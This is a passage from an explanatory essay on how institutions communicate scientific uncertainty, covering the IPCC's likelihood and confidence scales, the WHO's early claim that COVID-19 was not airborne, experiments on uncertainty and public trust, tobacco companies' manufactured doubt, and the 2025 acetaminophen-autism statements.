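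When evidence is limited and agreement is low, authors should report those two ratings without a confidence level. When evidence is robust and agreement is high, they can give either a confidence level or a probability. If they give only a probability, the reader should assume that confidence is high or very high. A reader who doesn't know this rule could easily think that nobody had assessed the evidence.

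The grid can separate mixed evidence ("robust evidence, low agreement") from scarce evidence ("limited evidence, high agreement"). But authors may summarise either as "medium confidence", which leaves the reader unable to tell them apart. The ratings for evidence and agreement also overlap, because consistency counts towards the strength of the evidence. A team could therefore lower both ratings because of the same conflict between studies.

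Authors use six criteria to match their wording to what they know. If they can't tell whether a quantity will rise or fall, they should report only evidence and agreement, and explain what could push it either way. If they know the direction but not the size, they may add a confidence level. If they can defend a range, they should give its probability where possible, and if they know enough, they should give the full probability distribution. In every case, the chapter must contain a "traceable account" of how they weighed the evidence. Authors should also rate each finding separately from any finding it depends on, which guards against the "layering" that the WMD Commission found in the Iraq estimate.

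### How the authors worded one finding

The Sixth Assessment Report used both scales to describe climate sensitivity, the warming that would eventually follow if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubled and stayed there. Its best estimate was 3°C, with a likely range of 2.5°C to 4°C and a very likely range of 2°C to 5°C. It assigned high confidence to each of these limits except 5°C, which it assigned medium confidence.

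The IPCC assessed climate sensitivity using four kinds of evidence: the physics of feedbacks such as changes in cloud, the warming since the nineteenth century, the climates of the distant past, and patterns across climate models that link sensitivity to things observable today. The results agreed well enough for the IPCC to give probabilities as well as a confidence level. It considered the two ends of the range separately. All four kinds of evidence helped to rule out a sensitivity below 1.5°C, but even together they could not rule out one above 5°C, so the IPCC kept 5°C as the upper limit but lowered its confidence in it.

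A "very likely" range leaves up to a 10% chance that the true figure lies outside it. If that chance divides evenly between the two ends, there is up to a 5% chance of a sensitivity above 5°C, and the medium confidence means that new evidence could change this. Somebody planning sea defences for a city may have to prepare for risks with less than a 5% chance, and would need to know more about the upper end of the range than about the best estimate.

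The same report's best-known finding, that human influence has unequivocally warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land, uses neither scale. Mastrandrea and colleagues allow authors to state a finding as fact when the evidence is overwhelming. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reflections from the IPCC Plenary in Lima on the Road to COP30* presents this finding as the next step after the Fifth Assessment Report (2013–14), whose authors were more than 95% sure that human activity was the dominant cause of recent warming. The evidence did get stronger, but the newer claim is also easier to support, because "has warmed" requires only that people caused some of the warming, while "dominant cause" requires that they caused more than half. The later authors still gave a range for the amount of warming people had caused, which was likely 0.8°C to 1.3°C, compared with an observed total of about 1.1°C.

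### What readers make of the words

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested whether readers understand the likelihood terms as the IPCC intends. They recruited 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community and showed them 13 sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report. The researchers had altered four of the sentences so that "unlikely" and "very unlikely" appeared often enough. For each sentence, the volunteers gave the probability they thought the IPCC meant, and the lowest and highest plausible values.

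One group saw only the sentences. A second could also open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time. The other two groups saw a numerical range beside each term, with one group shown the IPCC's full range and the other a narrower range within it. The table below combines the first two groups into one category and the last two into another.

| Term | IPCC range | Median reading, words only | Median reading, numbers printed |
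|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

Without printed numbers, the typical reader saw no difference between "unlikely" and "very unlikely". Answers also varied widely, and a quarter of the volunteers took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. The clickable table helped only a little. With it, 6% of volunteers gave a range for "very likely" that fitted the IPCC's definition, compared with 3% without it. Printing numbers in the sentence reduced the share of best estimates outside the intended range from 53% to 41%.

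Some of the altered sentences were awkward, such as one saying it was very unlikely that heat waves "will not continue to become more frequent". A reader who missed the second negative would give far too high a number. But the researchers found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term, so awkward wording probably doesn't explain much of the result.

The volunteers in the first study came from one American university community. For a second study in 2014, Budescu and three colleagues collected almost 11,000 responses in 24 countries and 17 languages, using eight IPCC sentences. They randomly assigned people to see the likelihood terms either alone or with the IPCC's numerical ranges beside them. In every sample, people read the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Mother Jones' *It Is "Very Likely" That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming*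 (2014) gives 41% as the public's average reading of "very unlikely". Verma, Howgego and Padma reported for the news site SciDev.Net that 27% of readers understood the terms correctly from the words alone, and 40% with the numbers.

So most people gave a figure outside the range even when they could see the range. Budescu told SciDev.Net that some may have let their own views of the climate influence their answers, though the researchers had asked only what the authors meant. If so, part of the gap reflects disagreement, which clearer wording won't remove.

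Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, proposed that the IPCC print a range every time it uses a likelihood term, let authors narrow that range when they know more, and move the boundaries to match ordinary usage. He and his colleagues derived new boundaries from American answers and tested them on British and Australian ones. About 40% of the British and Australian interpretations fell within the new boundaries, compared with 26% for the IPCC's.

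The IPCC could easily print the ranges beside the terms. Moving the boundaries would have a larger drawback, because "very likely" would no longer mean the same in new reports as in old ones. The IPCC did neither in the Sixth Assessment Report, where the summaries define the terms in a footnote.

IPCC authors disagreed about the 2014 study. Shreekant Gupta told SciDev.Net that the IPCC should consider it carefully. N. H. Ravindranath saw no need for change, arguing that policymakers from 195 countries had understood the terms and none had seriously objected. The lack of objections is weak evidence of understanding, because the members of Sherman Kent's board did not object to "serious possibility" either, although they disagreed widely about the odds it stood for.

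### The glacier date and the 2010 review

Before 2010, the IPCC attached odds to its confidence levels. "High confidence" meant about an 8 in 10 chance of being correct, which made it hard to distinguish from a likelihood. The teams writing different volumes could also choose between several ways of describing uncertainty. An error in the Fourth Assessment Report (2007) drew attention to how authors used these terms. In 2010, Mastrandrea and colleagues removed the odds and told authors not to treat confidence as a probability.

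The chapter on Asia described the likelihood that the Himalayan glaciers would disappear by 2035 as "very high". Many of these glaciers are hundreds of metres thick and could not melt so quickly. The authors took the date from a report by the conservation group WWF, which had relied on a 1999 magazine article about one glaciologist's views. "Very high" belonged to the confidence scale, not the likelihood scale. When the Japanese government reviewed a draft, it asked which level of likelihood the authors meant. They replied that they had made appropriate revisions, but the phrase stayed in the published text.

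The IPCC admitted in January 2010 that the claim was poorly substantiated and that the authors had not properly applied its standards of evidence. Its defenders pointed out that the date appeared in one paragraph of a very long volume and not in the summary for policymakers. They added that the broader finding, that glaciers were shrinking, was sound. Both points are fair, but the scales are meant to show readers how well supported a claim is, and readers could not have told from the wording that this one had almost no evidence behind it.

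The UN and the IPCC then asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to review the IPCC's procedures. The reviewers reported later that year that the volume on impacts had assigned high confidence to some statements with little evidence behind them and to others too vague to refute. For example, "climate change could affect some crops in some regions" would deserve very high confidence but would not be useful. The reviewers recommended that every working group rate evidence and agreement, and that authors give probabilities only for well-defined outcomes with enough evidence.

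Mastrandrea and colleagues addressed much of this. Under their rule about traceable accounts, the Asia chapter would have had to describe the evidence for the 2035 date. They also warn against findings so general that they "lose substantive meaning". The IPCC's papers responding to the review also include guidance on using literature, guidance for the editors who oversee the handling of reviewers' comments, and a proposed procedure for correcting errors in earlier reports.

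### Uneven use and cautious drafting

Researchers criticised the Fifth Assessment Report for applying the common rules inconsistently. In *Confident, likely, or both*, Janzwood also found inconsistency in the IPCC's later special reports, along with a growing preference for confidence terms over likelihood terms.

Some of this variation is reasonable. Physical scientists have long temperature records and can often calculate a probability, while authors assessing how farmers adapt may have only a few dozen case studies. That is why the guidance lets authors choose between the scales. But the variation makes it hard for readers to compare "likely" in one volume with "high confidence" in another. It also makes the IPCC's calibration hard to check, because confidence levels have no numbers to score and many of the likelihoods concern the distant future.

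Some researchers have proposed a mathematical model that relates likelihood to confidence, so that decision-makers could use both in one calculation. *The IPCC Uncertainty Framework*, a reply to that proposal, argues that the IPCC could not apply the model coherently and that trying to do so might mislead readers.

A more serious charge is that drafting by consensus makes the IPCC understate risk. Governments approve each summary for policymakers line by line, normally by consensus, so one determined delegation can hold up a sentence until the authors soften it. Scientists may also prefer a cautious statement that all of them can sign. In 2007 the IPCC projected a sea-level rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s, leaving out faster ice flow from Greenland and Antarctica because the authors could not yet quantify it. They said that 59 centimetres was not an upper limit, but anyone who read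 only the table could easily take it for one. In a 2007 article cited by Budescu and colleagues, Michael Oppenheimer and others urged the IPCC to put less emphasis on consensus and more on what its models might be getting wrong.

One reply is that governments negotiate only the summary. They accept or reject the full report as a whole, although authors may later adjust its chapters slightly to match the summary. Another is that the IPCC has changed its practice. Mastrandrea and colleagues ask authors to describe unlikely outcomes that would do great damage. In 2021, the authors gave a likely range for sea-level rise of about 0.6 to 1 metre by 2100 under very high emissions, and added with low confidence that they could not rule out a rise approaching 2 metres.

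The glacier date also shows that the IPCC can overstate a risk, so the charge doesn't hold for every finding. Still, Mastrandrea and colleagues share part of the critics' concern. They warn that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and they suggest that members write down their own estimates before discussion. An overconfident group gives too narrow a range, which leaves out extreme outcomes at both ends, and with climate change the worse end usually matters more.

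### Proposals for the Seventh Assessment Report

In February 2025 the IPCC's member governments approved two workshops on new methods of assessment, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–28 February 2025* (2025). Scientists and other experts met in Reading, England, a year later. The IPCC's *Background material* (2026) for the workshops still cites the 2010 note as the basis for confidence statements. Steering committee members wrote it, and the IPCC has not endorsed or reviewed it.

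One proposal is to add GRADE, a system for rating the certainty of medical evidence, to the IPCC's existing guidance. *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*, a 2026 preprint by Klaas Miersch and colleagues, proposes using systematic reviews as the basis for confidence statements about whether climate policies worked. According to the preprint, such statements now often come from expert judgement that others can't replicate. Systematic reviews would make it easier to follow how the evidence led to a rating, though someone would still have to judge the quality of the studies.

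The background document also suggests that AI could help to find and sort climate research, which now doubles in volume every five or six years. But it lists assigning confidence and likelihood ratings among the things that AI "cannot" do, and says that incremental improvements won't remove such limits. Its reasons are that ratings require expert judgement, including unpublished knowledge, and that general-purpose language models tend to be overconfident. The second reason comes from tests of particular models, so it supports "should not do this yet" better than "cannot". A stronger argument for keeping the task with people is that IPCC authors have to explain and defend each rating to reviewers and governments.

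The University of Reading says the workshops produced recommendations for the IPCC. The IPCC does not appear to have replaced the 2010 scales since then. Outside experts could review the first full draft of the volume on physical science from 10 August to 2 October 2026 (IPCC, 2026), so the volume's authors would now receive any new scale partway through their work.

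## COVID-19 and airborne spread: what overstatement and admitted uncertainty do to trust

Health authorities facing a new disease may have only days to agree on their wording, whereas the IPCC's authors have years. On 28 March 2020, the World Health Organization (WHO) began a social media post with "FACT: #COVID19 is NOT airborne". The WHO said that the virus spread mainly through droplets from coughs, sneezes and speech, and told people to keep a metre apart, wash their hands and disinfect surfaces. It gave no likelihood or confidence level and did not mention that the advice might change.

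The claim mattered because it affected how people protected themselves. Large droplets fall to the ground within a metre or two, so staying that far apart works well against them. Smaller particles, called aerosols, can float in a room for minutes or hours. If they carry the virus, someone on the far side of a stuffy room may be at risk, so people also need fresh air and close-fitting masks.

### What the evidence supported in March 2020

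The WHO was more careful in a scientific brief it published at about the same time. It accepted that airborne spread might be possible during some hospital procedures, such as putting a breathing tube into a patient, and called for more studies of the air in patients' rooms. It also cited an analysis of 75,465 cases in China, in which nobody had reported airborne spread. That was weak evidence against airborne spread, because investigators at the time mostly looked for infections among close contacts.

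People usually caught the virus from somebody near them, but this could not show whether it spread by droplets or aerosols. The pattern seemed to favour droplets, yet aerosols, like cigarette smoke, are thickest near their source, so either route would produce it.

Some evidence suggested that the virus could spread through the air. On 17 March, American researchers reported that it had stayed infectious in an artificial aerosol for the three hours of their experiment. The WHO objected that the powerful machine used to make the aerosol did not reproduce a human cough. Earlier research had linked air currents in a Hong Kong housing estate to an outbreak of SARS, a disease caused by a closely related virus. None of this showed that COVID-19 spread through the air in everyday life.

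Newspapers reported a more telling outbreak the day after the WHO's message. A choir in Washington State had practised indoors for two and a half hours on 10 March, and investigators later counted 53 confirmed or probable cases among the 61 people who attended.

The evidence on 28 March was scarce, and it would have supported a sentence like this:

> COVID-19 appears to spread mainly between people who are close together, but we do not yet know how much it also spreads through the air in a shared room.

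The WHO had reasons to avoid the word "airborne". In hospitals it is a technical label for diseases such as measles and tuberculosis, for which staff must use respirators and specially ventilated rooms. COVID-19 seemed much less contagious than measles. Respirators were running out, and many poorer countries could not have met the stricter standard. Officials also wanted strong evidence before changing advice that applied to the whole world.

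These were good reasons for not declaring the virus airborne and for saving respirators for the staff at greatest risk, but they did not support the claim that it was not airborne. The WHO could have stated how likely airborne spread was separately from what to do about it. Suppose an adviser thought there was only a 20% chance that airborne spread mattered outside hospitals. Opening a window would have been worth doing because it takes almost no effort. Giving every nurse a respirator might not have been, if that meant taking respirators from staff who put breathing tubes into patients.

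Japan's government did something like this in March 2020, when it told people to avoid closed spaces, crowded places and close contact, without waiting for proof of how the virus travelled.

### How the advice changed

In early April a group of scientists led by Lidia Morawska, an aerosol physicist in Brisbane, tried and failed to persuade the WHO that the virus was airborne. On 6 July she and Donald Milton, an American expert on how respiratory viruses spread, published an appeal to health authorities with the support of 239 scientists. Three days later the WHO accepted that it could not rule out short-range aerosol spread in crowded, poorly ventilated rooms.

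The WHO made the remaining changes slowly. It published a guide to ventilation in March 2021, and by the end of April its public information page explained that aerosols could carry the virus further than a metre. It added the word "airborne" to that page in December 2021. It did not publicise the error in its original message as prominently as the message itself. In late 2022 its departing chief scientist, Soumya Swaminathan, said that the WHO should have acted much earlier on the evidence it had.

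Part of the dispute was about words. Infection specialists usually called anything larger than 5 micrometres a droplet and assumed that it fell quickly. But a particle of that size takes about half an hour to fall from head height in still air, and much larger ones can float long enough for somebody nearby to inhale them. In April 2024 the WHO published a report on terminology, agreed with several public health agencies, that dropped the cut-off. The report calls all such spread "through the air" and distinguishes between inhaling particles and having them land directly on the mouth, nose or eyes. It did not settle which precautions each disease requires.

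Nobody can say how many infections better advice would have prevented, because governments made their own rules and some would have ignored advice about ventilation. Nobody can isolate the message's effect on trust in the WHO either, because the WHO was facing several other controversies that year. Researchers can test part of the question by randomly assigning people to read firm or uncertain statements and comparing their reactions.

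### Ranges and vague caveats

Many officials, doctors and journalists worry that people will stop trusting them if they admit uncertainty. Some psychologists have argued that being open about it "does more harm than good". *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports tests of this in four online experiments and one on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total.

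The researchers asked separately about trust in the number and trust in its source. A reader who learns that a figure is only an estimate may reasonably rely on it a little less. Officials usually worry more about trust in the source, because a reader who stops trusting a statistics office will also doubt its next figure.

In the first experiment, 1,122 people read about unemployment in the UK, tigers in India or global warming. One group read a plain figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. A second group also saw a range, in this case 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third read that there was "some uncertainty around this estimate, it could be somewhat higher or lower".

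On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.5 for the plain figure, 4.3 with the range and 3.5 with the vague caveat. The difference between the plain figure and the range was small enough to be due to chance. Trust in the report's writers was just under 4.6 with either the plain figure or the range. It fell to 4.2 with the caveat.

The researchers then combined the results of all four online experiments. The table shows the effects compared with a plain figure in standard deviations, which measure how much people's answers normally vary.

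| Effect on | Figure with a range | Figure with a vague caveat |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seems | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

A randomly chosen person who read the figure with a range would trust the number more than a randomly chosen person who read the plain figure about 46% of the time. With the vague caveat, this falls to about 35%. If the extra wording made no difference, it would be 50%. These estimates assume that the answers follow a bell curve.

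The range slightly reduced trust in the number and had no detectable effect on trust in the source. The vague caveat did more damage, probably because it left people to guess the size of the error. The unemployment range extended only about 5% either side of the estimate, but readers who saw "somewhat higher or lower" may have imagined something much larger. If so, the caveat was true but made the estimate seem less certain than it was.

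Adding "estimated" or "around" to a figure had no measurable effect on trust, but it also did not make people see the figure as more uncertain. In the third experiment, with 1,200 people, a range lowered trust in the number when given alone, but not when it followed a central figure.

The fourth experiment used a more divisive subject, migration from the EU, and a sample of 1,050 people that matched the UK population in age, gender and region. People who disliked immigration began with less trust in the figure and the civil servants responsible for it than people who welcomed immigration, but both groups reacted to the stated uncertainty in much the same way. The vague caveat reduced trust in the figure by 0.42 standard deviations, and none of the versions reduced trust in the civil servants.

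In the field experiment, BBC News showed visitors one of three versions of a real article on 15 October 2019. Some read that unemployment had risen to 3.9%, some read "an estimated 3.9%", and some also saw the range of 3.7% to 4.1%. Among the final 1,531 readers, those who saw the range thought the figure slightly less certain, but neither addition affected trust in the figure or the statisticians. The readers had chosen to take part, and about three-quarters were men, so they were not typical of the public. Still, the result makes it less likely that the online findings were due only to the artificial setting.

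Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, repeated the comparison in 12 countries during the first months of the pandemic. They told 10,519 people that about 17% of those aged 70 to 80 who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care. Some also saw a range of 10% to 34%, and others saw a vague caveat.

The range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points out of seven, and the caveat lowered it by 0.26. The caveat lowered trust in the source by 0.12 points. The range lowered it by 0.06, which was not clearly different from zero, and the data fit poorly with a loss much above 0.12. This is more reassuring than a null result from a small study, which could easily miss a serious loss. The effects on trust in the number were similar across countries, except that the range lowered it more in South Korea.

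### What ranges failed to convey

A range may also leave trust intact because readers hardly notice it. In a second study, of 2,309 people in the UK, Kerr and colleagues showed some participants a forecast of 591 COVID-19 deaths a day for the following week, with a range of 371 to 1,081. These participants thought the number was no more uncertain than those who saw 591 alone did, even though the range was wide enough to matter for planning hospital beds.

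In an experiment with 877 people, Van der Bles and colleagues showed some participants an uncertainty range half as wide as the original and others one twice as wide. The width did not significantly change how uncertain the number seemed. The researchers suggest that people lacked the context to judge whether a range was wide or narrow.

An institution can usually add a range to an estimate without losing readers' trust, but it can't assume they will correctly judge from the range how uncertain the estimate is. It may need to explain what the range means for a decision, for example that hospitals would run out of beds at the upper end.

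Some earlier studies gave less encouraging results. Kerr and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who saw a forecast of COVID-19 deaths as a range expressed less trust in scientists generally than people who saw a single number. Trust in scientists generally is different from trust in the people who produced the figure, and a range might affect one without the other. In older research by Branden Johnson and Paul Slovic, ranges made an agency seem honest and competent to some people and dishonest or incompetent to others, a split that an average effect near zero can hide.

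None of the experiments by van der Bles and Kerr and their colleagues found that admitting uncertainty raised trust, though studies of earthquake and climate projections have sometimes found such a gain. The results for ordinary statistics support the weaker claim that giving a numerical range usually does little harm to trust.

### When a firm claim later fails

Those experiments measured trust immediately after people read a statement, but a firm claim may reduce trust only later, when better evidence contradicts it. Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022), in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, tested this with 328 UK adults in November 2020, before most people had heard how well the COVID-19 vaccines worked.

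Participants imagined a government representative announcing a new vaccine. In the firm version, the representative confirmed that it was 60% effective, said it would drive down infections and promised that the government would be able to lift restrictions. In the other version, the representative gave a range of 50% to 70%, explained that the data did not allow a more precise figure, and said that the vaccine would "hopefully" reduce infections. All participants then imagined that, a week later, they found reliable research showing the vaccine was closer to 40% effective.

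The two groups trusted the representative equally at first, although the researchers had expected the firm announcement to win more trust. After the bad news, trust fell in both groups, but it fell further among people who had heard the firm announcement, leaving them 0.34 standard deviations below the others. Their willingness to take the vaccine also fell further, though the final gap in willingness between the groups was small enough that chance could explain it.

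The true figure of 40% was outside the cautious representative's range of 50% to 70%, so that representative was also wrong. People still judged them less harshly. They may have been responding to the explanation, the admission that some things were unknown, or the absence of promises about restrictions. The experiment changed all of these at once, so it can't show which one mattered.

Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns, in *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*, isolated the effect of giving a range more cleanly. In December 2020 they surveyed 2,165 people in the UK about a hypothetical COVID-19 vaccine. Some read only that it was 90% effective. Others also saw a range of 83% to 97%, either alone or with an explanation of why the manufacturer could not be exact. All of them later read that the vaccine had turned out to be 83% effective, the bottom of the range. Parallel groups read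 about serious side effects, first estimated at 2 in 10,000, with a range of 1 to 6, and later put at 6 in 10,000.

Adding the range did not reduce people's willingness to be vaccinated at the first stage. After the effectiveness figure fell, people who had seen the range alone were 0.28 points more willing than those who had seen only the 90%, on a scale from 0 to 6. Part of that gap existed before the figure fell. When Stedtnitz and colleagues compared how much willingness dropped in each group, the drop was about 0.12 points smaller for people who had seen the range alone and about 0.20 points smaller for those who had seen the range with an explanation. For side effects, the differences were smaller and could have been due to chance.

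Surprise seems to explain at least some of the benefit. Of the people who had seen only the 90% figure, 84% said the vaccine was less effective than the manufacturer had led them to expect. Fewer of those who had seen the range said this (61%), because the range had included 83%.

In the study by Stedtnitz and colleagues, people who read that 2 in 10,000 would suffer a serious side effect were 0.67 points less willing to take the vaccine than people who received no information about it. Adding a range to that figure did not reduce willingness further. Mentioning the side effect at all had caused the drop, so an official who wants to maximise uptake next week has a reason to say nothing about it. Stedtnitz and colleagues reply that no democratic government can keep side effects secret once they appear. That is probably right about serious harms, though it may be too optimistic about rare ones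 that take years to identify.

Batteux and colleagues asked about trust in the speaker, while Stedtnitz and colleagues asked about the vaccine and people's willingness to take it. Together, the studies suggest that admitting uncertainty can soften the effect of bad news, but the evidence about trust in the speaker comes from the smaller study. Batteux and colleagues also cite mixed results from other fields. After reading that a terrorist attack had occurred, people found intelligence forecasters who had admitted uncertainty more credible and less blameworthy. In geological forecasts, uncertain wording made no clear difference.

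### Balanced summaries and weak evidence

In March 2020 the WHO had little good evidence about a yes-or-no question, so the results for numerical ranges may not apply. *The effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making* (Schneider, Freeman and colleagues, 2022) came closer to that problem in three experiments with 6,489 people. Participants saw an estimate of how many people who tested positive for COVID-19 would die (8 in 100 in the first experiment), and some also read a sentence about the quality of the evidence behind it.

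When people read in that sentence that the evidence was poor, or that its quality was uncertain, they trusted the information less and relied on it less in decisions. Saying the evidence was good made no significant difference compared with saying nothing. Giving a reason for the rating, such as a lack of data, did not change these effects.

People therefore seem to treat an unqualified claim much as they treat a claim backed by good evidence. If so, an authority that doesn't disclose that its evidence is weak is trusted more than the evidence justifies. Schneider and colleagues found a loss of trust in the information, and an honest warning about weak evidence should cause some loss. But people may discount the information too much and ignore a weak estimate even when it is the best one available.

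Health authorities often want to persuade as well as inform, which gives them another reason to leave out doubts. *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* (Kerr, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) compared persuasive official texts with balanced versions that described benefits and harms, stated uncertainties, explained how good the evidence was and corrected likely misunderstandings.

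In one study, 1,959 unvaccinated adults in the UK each read one of two texts about COVID-19 vaccines. The persuasive text came from the National Health Service's website and called the vaccines safe and effective. The balanced text added trial results and the frequency of common side effects. Average trust in the information did not differ significantly, at 5.3 out of seven for the persuasive text and 5.4 for the balanced one. A second study, of 1,034 people, used texts about whether to build a nuclear power station. There, the balanced text raised trust in the information by 0.17 standard deviations and trust in its producers by 0.20.

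Supporters and sceptics responded differently, which the averages do not show. People with negative views of vaccines or nuclear power trusted the balanced text more than the persuasive one. The choice of text made little difference to people with positive views, although the strongest supporters of vaccination, about 14% of the sample, trusted the persuasive version slightly more. A health authority that uses persuasive text to please its supporters may therefore lose the trust of sceptics, the people it most needs to reach.

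People who read the persuasive text about nuclear power trusted what they read less than those who read the balanced text, but they supported the new plant more. Kerr and colleagues did not record support before people read the texts, so the persuasive text may have raised support, the balanced text may have lowered it, or both. The vaccine texts produced no difference in willingness to be vaccinated. An institution that judges its messages only by how many people they persuade could still conclude that balanced messages are a mistake.

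### When experts disagree

Disagreement is the most serious exception to the reassuring results. Stedtnitz and colleagues cite a 2020 review by Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice, which found that people react most negatively to uncertainty when experts contradict one another. They react much less to the ordinary limits of data, such as a small sample. In discussing their balanced texts, Kerr and colleagues also note that conflicting or changing information has damaged the credibility of messages or their sources in some experiments.

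People may have sensible reasons for this. A margin of error suggests that researchers understand their data well enough to say how far wrong they might be. When researchers openly disagree, at least one side has probably made a mistake, and most readers can't tell which. They may also suspect that each side has picked the evidence that suits it.

The WHO began with little evidence about airborne spread and could have said so. Instead it stated as fact that COVID-19 was not airborne, and by July 2020 scientists who disagreed had to contradict it publicly. If the WHO had admitted earlier that the question was open, scientists would still have disagreed, but newspapers would have had less reason to present the disagreement as 239 scientists against the WHO. This is an inference from the review and from the studies of firm claims that failed, since no experiment has tested this sequence of events.

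Ranges do not solve the problem when experts are divided, because a range from 10% to 90% would hide the split, just as the forecaster's average of two conflicting models does. Reporting the split, as the US intelligence agencies did for the origin of COVID-19, may reduce trust somewhat. But an institution that leaves it out risks having one of the experts reveal it to a journalist.

### How far the experiments apply

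Nearly all these experiments used paid volunteers from online panels, mostly in the UK, and several samples were better educated than the general population. Participants read one or two short texts, often hypothetical, and answered questions within minutes. They reported what they trusted or intended to do, and researchers did not check whether they later got vaccinated. None of the experiments tested how people rely on answers from an AI system.

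The imaginary delays in Batteux and colleagues' trial matter most for the claim that admitting uncertainty helps later. The "week" between the announcement and the bad news took no time, so everyone could remember what the representative had said. In real life people forget, or hear only a headline that leaves out the range. But an authority in a real pandemic may have to correct itself many times, and the benefit of having warned people could grow with each correction. A single survey can't show which effect is larger.

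Other studies suggest that findings about expressing uncertainty in statistics may not apply to medical advice. Batteux and colleagues cite research in which patients had less confidence in doctors who expressed uncertainty in words. In another study, about a hypothetical new pandemic, people were less willing to take a vaccine when an official said "we are not sure exactly how effective it will be", and they trusted the official less. That wording is similar to the vague caveats that did badly elsewhere, and it gives people nothing to help them decide.

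The WHO would have found it difficult to express a statement about airborne spread as a range in March 2020. It could have given a probability, but it had little data to base one on, and people could have misread a phrase such as "unlikely", as they did the IPCC's terms. The closest tested model is the cautious vaccine announcement, in which the speaker said what was known, why the data could not settle the rest and what people could do in the meantime. Before the bad news arrived, people trusted that speaker as much as the one who made a firm announcement.

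## Claims of doubt and claims of cause: tobacco, vaccines and acetaminophen

The WHO sounded surer than its evidence allowed when it denied that COVID-19 was airborne. For decades, American cigarette makers instead claimed to doubt a danger that many of their own scientists accepted. Two US government statements from 2025, one about acetaminophen and one about vaccines, are harder to judge because each contains something true.

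### The cigarette makers

By the end of 1953 there was good evidence that smoking was harmful. In a 1950 study, Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill had compared 649 men who had lung cancer with 649 hospital patients who did not. Only 2 of the men with cancer were non-smokers, compared with 27 of the others, so the odds of being a smoker were about 14 times as high among the men with cancer. This estimate is imprecise because so few of the men with cancer were non-smokers, but other studies also linked smoking to lung cancer, and in December 1953 American researchers reported that cigarette tar caused cancer when they painted it on mice.

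That month the heads of almost every major US cigarette company met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. According to Trinity College's *Conspiring to Fight Science*, they agreed to jointly use public relations to fight the evidence. On 4 January 1954 they published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers. *TIRC Announced*, a document in an archive of industry papers, puts the intended audience at 43 million Americans.

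In the text, which PBS reproduces, the companies cited unnamed "distinguished authorities" to claim there was "no proof that cigarette smoking is one of the causes" of lung cancer. They said the authorities disagreed about the cause, and that the statistics linking smoking to the disease could apply equally well to many other aspects of modern life. They also said they believed their products were not injurious to health.

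Some of this was defensible in January 1954. Lung cancer has several causes, and a few eminent statisticians doubted the link with smoking. But smokers did not need proof to make a decision. Someone who thought there was a 30% chance that cigarettes caused lung cancer would have had a good reason to stop. The companies did not say how likely the link was, and "no proof" could describe a 30% chance or a 95% chance.

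Tobacco companies expressed less doubt in private than in public. In February 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at R. J. Reynolds, reviewed the research for the company and concluded that it tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. Three scientists from the British tobacco industry toured American companies and laboratories in 1958 and reported that all but one of the people they met believed smoking caused the disease. Frontline's *Addison Yeaman Memo* reproduces a July 1963 memo in which the general counsel of the cigarette company Brown & Williamson acknowledged that nicotine was addictive.

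In January 1964 the US Surgeon General published a 14-month review whose main finding was that smoking "is causally related to lung cancer in men" (quoted in the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Blowing Smoke*). In 1969 an unnamed author at Brown & Williamson proposed making the tobacco companies' case in cigarette advertisements. "Doubt is our product," the author wrote, because it was the best way to compete with the "body of fact" in the public's mind (quoted in SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal*). In a 1972 memo, Fred Panzer of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying group, described the strategy of the previous two decades as "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". The US government quoted the memo in its 1999 complaint against the companies, extracts of which appear on SourceWatch.

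Panzer's description explains why the strategy was hard to refute. Evidence can contradict a company's claim that cigarettes are safe, but a company that says only that the question is still open can repeat this after every new study and call for more research.

That lawsuit ended in August 2006, when Judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the companies had broken the federal racketeering law by conspiring to deceive the public. She found that they had known for decades that smoking caused disease and that nicotine was addictive, but had publicly denied or disputed both. An appeals court upheld most of the ruling in 2009. The companies began publishing the corrections she had ordered in late 2017, more than 60 years after the "Frank Statement".

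### Acetaminophen and autism

On 22 September 2025 President Trump, his health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., and other officials held a briefing about acetaminophen, the painkiller sold as Tylenol and also called paracetamol. *Trump administration links acetaminophen use in pregnancy to autism risk* (epocrates, 2025) reports their claim that taking it during pregnancy may raise a child's chance of autism. The president urged pregnant women not to take it.

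The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, was more careful in its notice that day. It said it had begun changing the drug's label to reflect evidence that use in pregnancy "may be associated with" autism and ADHD. Its commissioner, Marty Makary, referred to "a considerable body of evidence". But the FDA also wrote that "a causal relationship has not been established" and acknowledged that some published research had contrary findings.

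A woman who heard only the briefing could reasonably conclude that the government had found a cause of autism. If she read the notice to the end, she would learn that high fevers in pregnancy can harm the child, that acetaminophen is the only over-the-counter drug approved to treat them, and that aspirin and ibuprofen have well-documented harms to the fetus. Makary appealed to the precautionary principle, which calls for avoiding a possible harm before there is proof of it. Precaution makes most sense when it carries little risk, but the FDA's notice suggests that avoiding acetaminophen could do considerable harm.

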